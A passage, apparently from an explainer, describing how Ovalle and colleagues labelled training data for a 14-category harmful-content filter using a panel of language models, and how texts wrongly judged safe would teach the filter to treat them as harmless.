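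The training data still relies on the binary question, though. A panel of language models first judged whether each text was safe or harmful, then named the categories that the harmful ones violated. Ovalle and colleagues realised that a harmful text didn't necessarily lack the categories the panel left unnamed, because harms such as fraud and other illegal activities often occur together, so they left most of those categories out of training for that text instead of counting them as negative. For texts that the panel judged safe, they counted all 14 categories as negative. If the panel wrongly called a post like C safe, the filter would be trained to treat it as free of every kind of harm, including hate.
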